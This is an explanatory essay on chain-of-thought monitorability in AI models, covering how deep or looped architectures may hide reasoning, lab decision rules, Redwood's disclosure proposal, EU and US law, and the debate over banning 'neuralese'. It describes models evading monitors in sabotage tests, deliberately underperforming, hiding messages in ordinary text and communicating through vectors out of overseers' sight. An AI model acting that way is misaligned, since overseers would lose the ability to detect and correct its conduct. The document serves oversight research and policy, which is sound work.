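Training on a test can be worthwhile even if it makes the last factor worse, provided it improves the odds before the test by more. To use MacDermott's numbers, suppose training on the test made every model pass but also raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The test would be useless, but the lab would get better odds from one run than it previously got from five or six.

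The reply also argues that a lab might be willing to throw away only a few runs, at a hypothetical $10 billion each. Because the same people would design those runs with similar methods and data, if one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. The reply recommends using tests on throwaway runs to learn which ideas are bad, instead of waiting to reject finished models. For architecture, that means small trials, so the advice helps only to the extent that their results hold for large models.

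Both posts concern tests for misalignment, whereas a monitorability score measures how well overseers could detect it. The distinction between selection and training still applies, but the score can mislead even if the model doesn't cheat. A design could do well on the measured signal and badly on the one that matters, as Carmichael's probe did when it performed near chance on fluent falsehoods. Staff could also game the score, for instance by adding probe tokens until a model passed. Fixing the test procedure in advance and having a separate team do the measuring would make this harder.

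A measure kept out of training can still become less reliable. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a 2026 post on work at Aether Research, describes training a small model against one monitor in a coding task that rewarded cheating. Monitors not used in the training sometimes became worse at telling cheating from honest work. The experiments used a single model and task, so they show that this can happen but not how often. The post suggests measuring a few times during training, since the damage tends to build up gradually, but warns that repeated checks can turn into optimising for the measure.

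That warning applies to the checkpoint rule. A lab that only stops failing runs makes a yes-or-no decision at each check, which adds at most one bit of selection. If it instead keeps adjusting the data or learning rate until the score recovers, it is tuning the run to the measure and should judge the finished model with a different measure.

### What researchers recommend

Carmichael favours measuring trained candidates first and later choosing architectures and training recipes that keep the signal readable. Measuring takes little effort, but if labs choose designs this way, they will be acting on a pattern whose cause nobody knows.

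Korbak and colleagues' proposal is closest to a weighted trade. They ask developers to combine monitorability scores with estimates of how well their monitors work and how likely the model is to misbehave. They would accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising a model's reasoning dramatically improved its alignment. They also caution that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could rule out better safety methods, which is an argument against a rigid minimum.

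In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) says that developing these measures and using them in training and deployment decisions are robustly good ideas without significant downsides. Measurement takes few resources, which supports the claim about developing them. Using them in decisions can have a large downside if a false alarm ends a frontier training run, so that claim depends on the decision rule and the score's accuracy.

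Others would put more weight on alignment. The forum post *Should you train against the monitor?* says the answer depends on how much safety comes from a model's alignment and how much from its monitorability, and predicts that the balance will shift towards alignment over time. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* warns that acting on that view too early is risky, because training against a monitor may favour deception that is harder to detect. The same trade-off applies to architecture. A lab confident in its model's alignment has little reason to give up performance for readability, but it needs evidence for that confidence, and some of the evidence comes from monitoring.

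In December 2025, OpenAI said it planned to use its monitorability tests to inform decisions about models and data, but it justified releasing Astra mainly by the model's own alignment. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably stop being able to serve its current purpose within a year, and says there is no promising backup yet.

Better monitoring could also reduce the need to choose a different architecture. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about a finished answer, such as whether it had used a hint, generally made its behaviour easier to monitor, especially when its original reasoning was brief. Most of the benefit came from reading the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, because its direct answers revealed less. The lab needs to generate the extra text only when it wants a closer look, but the method still relies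 on the model revealing something in writing.

A lab could also improve monitorability through later training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for written reasoning that carries information about its final output. The method needs no labelled examples or monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular detector. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. If this works at frontier scale, a lab could choose an architecture for performance and make the model's reasoning easier to monitor afterwards. None of the three models had lost monitorability through added depth, so the method still needs testing on a model that writes less because its architecture lets it compute more between tokens.

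## Whether disclosure rules, industry norms or law could require it

A lab that sets its own rule on monitorability can drop it when a competitor pulls ahead. Firmer rules from outside could require labs to disclose what they build and test whether overseers can still monitor it, or could forbid certain designs. As of December 2026, laws in the EU and California require some disclosure and risk assessment from the largest developers, but they don't limit a model's depth or number of attention heads.

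### Reporting depth without revealing the design

A week after Astra's release, Redwood published a plan for disclosure, *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). Each company would report the approximate opaque serial depth of its models, and a third party would check the figures. Ideally, the company would publish the greatest depth among models in more than trivial use, and the depth of the models its own staff use widely. It would also publish its method and apply it to open models, so it could state its own figures as multiples of a known model's depth.

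Such a report would be more informative than OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-4. Suppose a company reported that its model was twice as deep as an open model with 32 layers. Outsiders would know that its design was far from one that passes activations from token to token throughout a response, but not whether the model ran 64 layers once or 32 layers twice.

Companies could object that a model's architecture is a trade secret. Redwood concedes that they would have to share some intellectual property, but replies that the public has a strong interest in seeing how they trade performance against monitorability. The plan also tries to limit what companies reveal. The third party might not need to see the architecture, because it could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. Interviews are weaker evidence than the model's code, but a company would struggle to maintain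 a figure that many of its engineers knew was false. Competitors would still learn some things, such as inferring from a sudden rise in depth that the company had found a use for looping, but the public needs to know that too.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes not intended for release. Redwood wants public understanding to keep up with new architectures, and points out that a company can abandon a design more easily early in development. Sheffield and colleagues give another reason to look beyond released models. A company could build a deep model that reasons in vectors, then distil it into a shallow model for sale. The shallow model might inherit skills it could not have learned alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and nobody could tell this from its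 own depth figure. They suggest that companies disclose when they distil from deep models.

Depth is also a poor measure of communication between models. AI agents that share parts of their stored keys and values can exchange information that no monitor can read while adding very little depth. Redwood therefore wants companies to disclose whether their agents use vectors to communicate or to store shared memories.

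Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow more unwritten reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies such designs, what test results would convince it that one is still easy to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know roughly how much compute and how many researchers each company devotes to researching these designs. These figures could alert outsiders to a change before any such model was built at large scale.

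### What EU law makes providers document

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act already requires companies to document a general-purpose model's architecture, number of parameters and key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". Depth and the number of attention heads could reasonably qualify as key design choices, so a company might have to explain them, but its reasons would not have to concern oversight. Moonshot's explanation for K2's 64 heads, that more would require too much computation on long texts, would seem to be enough.

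Companies do not have to publish this documentation. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) describes one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it keep the documentation for ten years after a model's release and give the relevant parts to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The code only encourages them to consider publishing any of it.

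The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most capable models. It requires a company to send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time of its release. The report includes a high-level description of the architecture and of how it differs from the company's other models on the market. It must also describe developments that materially change the risks. The code's examples include a novel architecture that materially improves efficiency or capability, and a chain of thought that has become less legible to people.

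A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still provide the information about such developments on time. A signatory that released a looped model with markedly better performance should therefore have told the AI Office about the design by release day. It must also have a detailed description of the architecture ready in case the office asks.

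This chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Kimi K2, at an estimated 3 × 10²⁴, is below that threshold. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they stress that the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way. They also worried that the AI Office lacked the capacity to follow frontier AI developments. The office would need that capacity to judge whether an unfamiliar architecture makes monitoring harder.

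The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply (*Overview of the Code of Practice*). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The largest gap concerns models that companies don't release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Under the code, signatories should assess risks throughout development, but their report to the AI Office is due only when a model goes on the market. A prototype that reasons in vectors and is never released might never appear in a report, whereas Redwood's plan would cover it if it were capable enough.

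### State laws and the federal bill

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. A developer could naturally discuss monitorability there but has no duty to measure it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. These duties partly overlap with the EU's, and METR, which evaluates AI models, drew on both for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

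New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law requires developers to report or justify a model's depth or number of attention heads.

Congress may replace both laws. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law. The bill would also let the federal government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). That power would be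 hard to use against a design whose main fault is making monitoring somewhat less reliable.

### Requiring tests of monitorability

A model's depth alone is not enough for a regulator to judge how well the model can be monitored, so Redwood also wants companies to publish evidence about this, perhaps every six months and whenever a new method greatly increases depth. Independent experts would see the unredacted results, check whether the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets.

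In one proposed test, a model gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and tries to complete both while a monitor reads its chain of thought. The more easily the monitor can stop the harmful task, the more monitorable the model is. Testers would begin with a simple instruction to avoid being caught, then search for better prompts, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Some training is necessary because a model might deliberately do badly on the test. Researchers could also study real cases of model misconduct in a company's records and look for the largest step in the model's plan that it didn't write down.

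Another measure would compare a model's general ability with its ability when it can't write out its reasoning. Better models generally improve at both, so the measure would be how much one rises relative to the other. Suppose earlier models typically gained 10 points without written reasoning for every 20 points they gained overall. If a new architecture gained 18 points without written reasoning for the same 20 overall, it would have moved an unusual amount of thinking out of its written reasoning.

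The EU code comes close to requiring such tests for some companies. Samwald and colleagues list a lack of transparency and the ability to evade human oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories must give enough outside evaluators access to their most capable released models, including any chains of thought. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and their reports must state the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold.

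These provisions could affect architecture indirectly. If a company's case for a model's safety depends on reading its chain of thought, a design that makes the text less informative weakens the case, and the company would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. It can also rely on other evidence, such as the model's own alignment, as OpenAI did with Astra.

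The code suits looped models better than a rule that considers only the design before training. Companies must update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, and the code lists using more computation when the model runs as one possible cause. Raising the number of loops after release could therefore require an updated report. If a company knows of an architectural difference that could make a new model materially riskier than an old one, it also can't skip a full assessment by claiming the new model is as safe.

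An industry body could run some of these tests. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an organisation that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who proposed a body like the one through which the US securities industry regulates its brokers. If the organisation tested only models that were ready for deployment, the company would already have chosen the architecture and paid for the training.

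### Norms and duties about design

Leading companies have endorsed a mild architectural preference through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In January 2026, the forum's *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning. The preference would last until interpretability methods provide similar insight. The forum also recommended publishing monitorability tests and advised against training chains of thought to look nice.

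Read literally, "all else equal" makes monitorability a tie-breaker, which usually wouldn't apply to a looped design because a company considering one usually expects it to perform better or cost less. Elsewhere in the brief, the forum goes further and says monitorability scores should guide decisions about algorithms, data and architectures. It gives the example of rejecting a change that would slightly improve a model but make its reasoning much less legible. But it adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. The brief doesn't limit depth, require companies to report anything or provide for anyone to check compliance, so a company could adopt a looped design and still say it had followed the advice.

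OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth doesn't bind the company either. It describes the models OpenAI had in September 2026 and contains no commitment about later ones. Hashim reports that when the news site Transformer asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the statement. Some researchers would have preferred a norm that no company gives up any monitorability for performance, because each small concession makes the next one easier to justify.

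Companies can also break a norm without meaning to. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* documents one such failure and credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding the same mistake. A norm about architecture would be harder to break by accident. A faulty training script can reward a model for its chain of thought without anyone noticing, but engineers are unlikely to build a model that loops its layers unintentionally.

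Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems are mostly those used for purposes that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful. If a company builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, that company becomes responsible for making the tool easy to oversee, but it usually has no say in the model's architecture. It could often comply by training staff, showing them the system's limits and letting them override its decisions, without anyone reading the model's activations or chain of thought.

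Lawmakers could borrow an idea from the documentation rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Annex 4*, developers must record "any possible trade-off" they made in choosing technical solutions to meet requirements that include human oversight. Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to give reasons for their design choices but doesn't mention trade-offs. If lawmakers added a similar trade-off rule for monitorability to Annex XI, a company would have to record what it gave up by choosing a deeper or looped model, and regulators wouldn't have to decide which architectures are acceptable.

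### Banning a design or testing the result

Researchers disagree about whether a stronger rule should restrict designs or set a standard for finished models. Much of this disagreement appears in a 2026 forum discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger opened it by proposing a test. Labs would agree to use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage undetected by a monitor, even when testers tried hard to help it. The monitor could use any interpretability methods the lab uses in practice.

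Hubinger argues that reasoning in vectors is harmful almost entirely because it makes sabotage easier to hide. If defenders of vector reasoning are right that interpretability can make up for the lost legibility, they should be able to show this in the test. A lab that failed could improve its monitor or go back to a more legible design. Hubinger would start with a joint statement or a transparency measure instead of a full ban, and thinks the hardest part is deciding how much help to give the model. With too little help, the test could miss a real danger, but training the model directly against the monitor might eventually make every model fail.

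The most detailed reply is an argument for restricting architecture as well. By the time a lab can run the test, many people will have worked for months on a model that the company badly wants to use. They would argue over whether the testers had pushed too hard or whether a patched monitor was now good enough, and the pressure would always be towards deployment. Switching to another architecture would mean paying for another training run, so the lab would be tempted to try a little fine-tuning instead.

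The reply also objects that tests cover only the kinds of misconduct researchers already know to look for. A chain of thought can reveal a problem nobody anticipated, and a lab that gave it up after passing a sabotage test would lose that chance with no change in its score. Some researchers also believe that models reasoning in vectors are more likely to develop hidden aims. A test of whether a monitor can catch sabotage would not measure that risk.

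Hubinger answers that a new architecture is easier to remove from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring. But this evidence may come too late. A new design might at first hardly change how much a model can reason without writing it down, but make that ability grow faster with each generation. Suppose ordinary models gain 10 points per generation on a test of unwritten reasoning, a new design gains 13, and the margin of error is 5 points. The new design would lead by 3 points after one generation, which could be noise, and by 9 after three. By then the company might have built its software, hardware plans and research around the new design.

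Others in the discussion disagreed about which rule would be easier to write. One thought terms such as "neuralese" were too vague to enforce and preferred Hubinger's test, while accepting that it would also limit ordinary models as they got better at reasoning without writing it out. Another pointed out that designs whose hidden computation grows without limit over time can be defined precisely in mathematical terms, so a law could cover them specifically. This participant gave such designs only about a 25% chance of becoming a problem, but expected the danger to grow quickly if they did.

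Bans on specific designs also have practical problems. A company could easily avoid a ban on looping by building an ordinary model with twice as many layers, which would have the same opaque depth. A ban on passing vectors between steps would cover DiffusionGemma, despite its good results in monitoring tests. A limit on opaque depth would apply equally to looped and ordinary models, but someone would have to decide where to set it.

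### Which measures suit a rule

NLS depth suits a rule because a company can calculate it before training. Sheffield and colleagues also consider it easier to define than monitorability, which requires testers to agree first on the tasks and on how hard to push the model. Applying NLS depth to new architectures still takes some judgement. Their definition does prevent a company from claiming a low depth by pointing to a separate, shallower model that gets the same benchmark scores.

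A fixed limit is hard to set because models of ordinary design already differ so much in depth. In the table, the deepest ordinary models are assumed to start at a depth of 17,000, the ceiling for current open models that reason in text, and to grow 22% deeper each year, as Sheffield and colleagues expect. The table shows how many times a company could loop a 32-layer model with a depth of 2,624 per pass without going deeper than those models.

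| Limit on NLS depth | Passes allowed for the 32-layer model | Years until the deepest ordinary models reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 50,000 | 19 | 5.4 |
| 100,000 | 38 | 8.9 |

A strict depth limit would soon rule out ordinary models, while a loose one would let a company loop a smaller model dozens of times. Any of these limits would rule out a full-bandwidth version of the 32-layer model, whose depth over a 1,000-token response would be about 2.6 million. A depth limit can therefore prevent a very large jump towards hidden reasoning, but it controls small steps poorly. Comparing each model with ordinary models of similar size would detect small steps sooner, but it would also count against looped models designed mainly to save memory.

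Depth is more useful for deciding which models need closer examination. A rule could require a company planning an unusually deep design to notify a regulator before training, agree on the monitoring tests and the passing standard, and try the design on a smaller model first. Setting the standard early would leave less to argue about later, though the company would still face pressure to deploy an expensive model.

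Tests of written reasoning are not yet consistent enough to be a legal pass mark on their own, because results depend on the questions, the monitor and how hard testers push the model. The reply to Hubinger suggests that companies could instead commit to publishing a wide range of results and have a third party check their methods. Companies would then have less reason to argue over a single score, and researchers could include experimental tests that are too unreliable to decide whether a company may use a model.

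Carmichael's ρ_partial is much less suitable. A company can measure it only after training, and its thresholds come from small models. A law that required a score above 0.15 would have excluded Llama 3.1 8B, even though probes for unsafe responses work well on that model. A rule on head count would be even harder to defend, because head count doesn't predict whether a model keeps Carmichael's signal.
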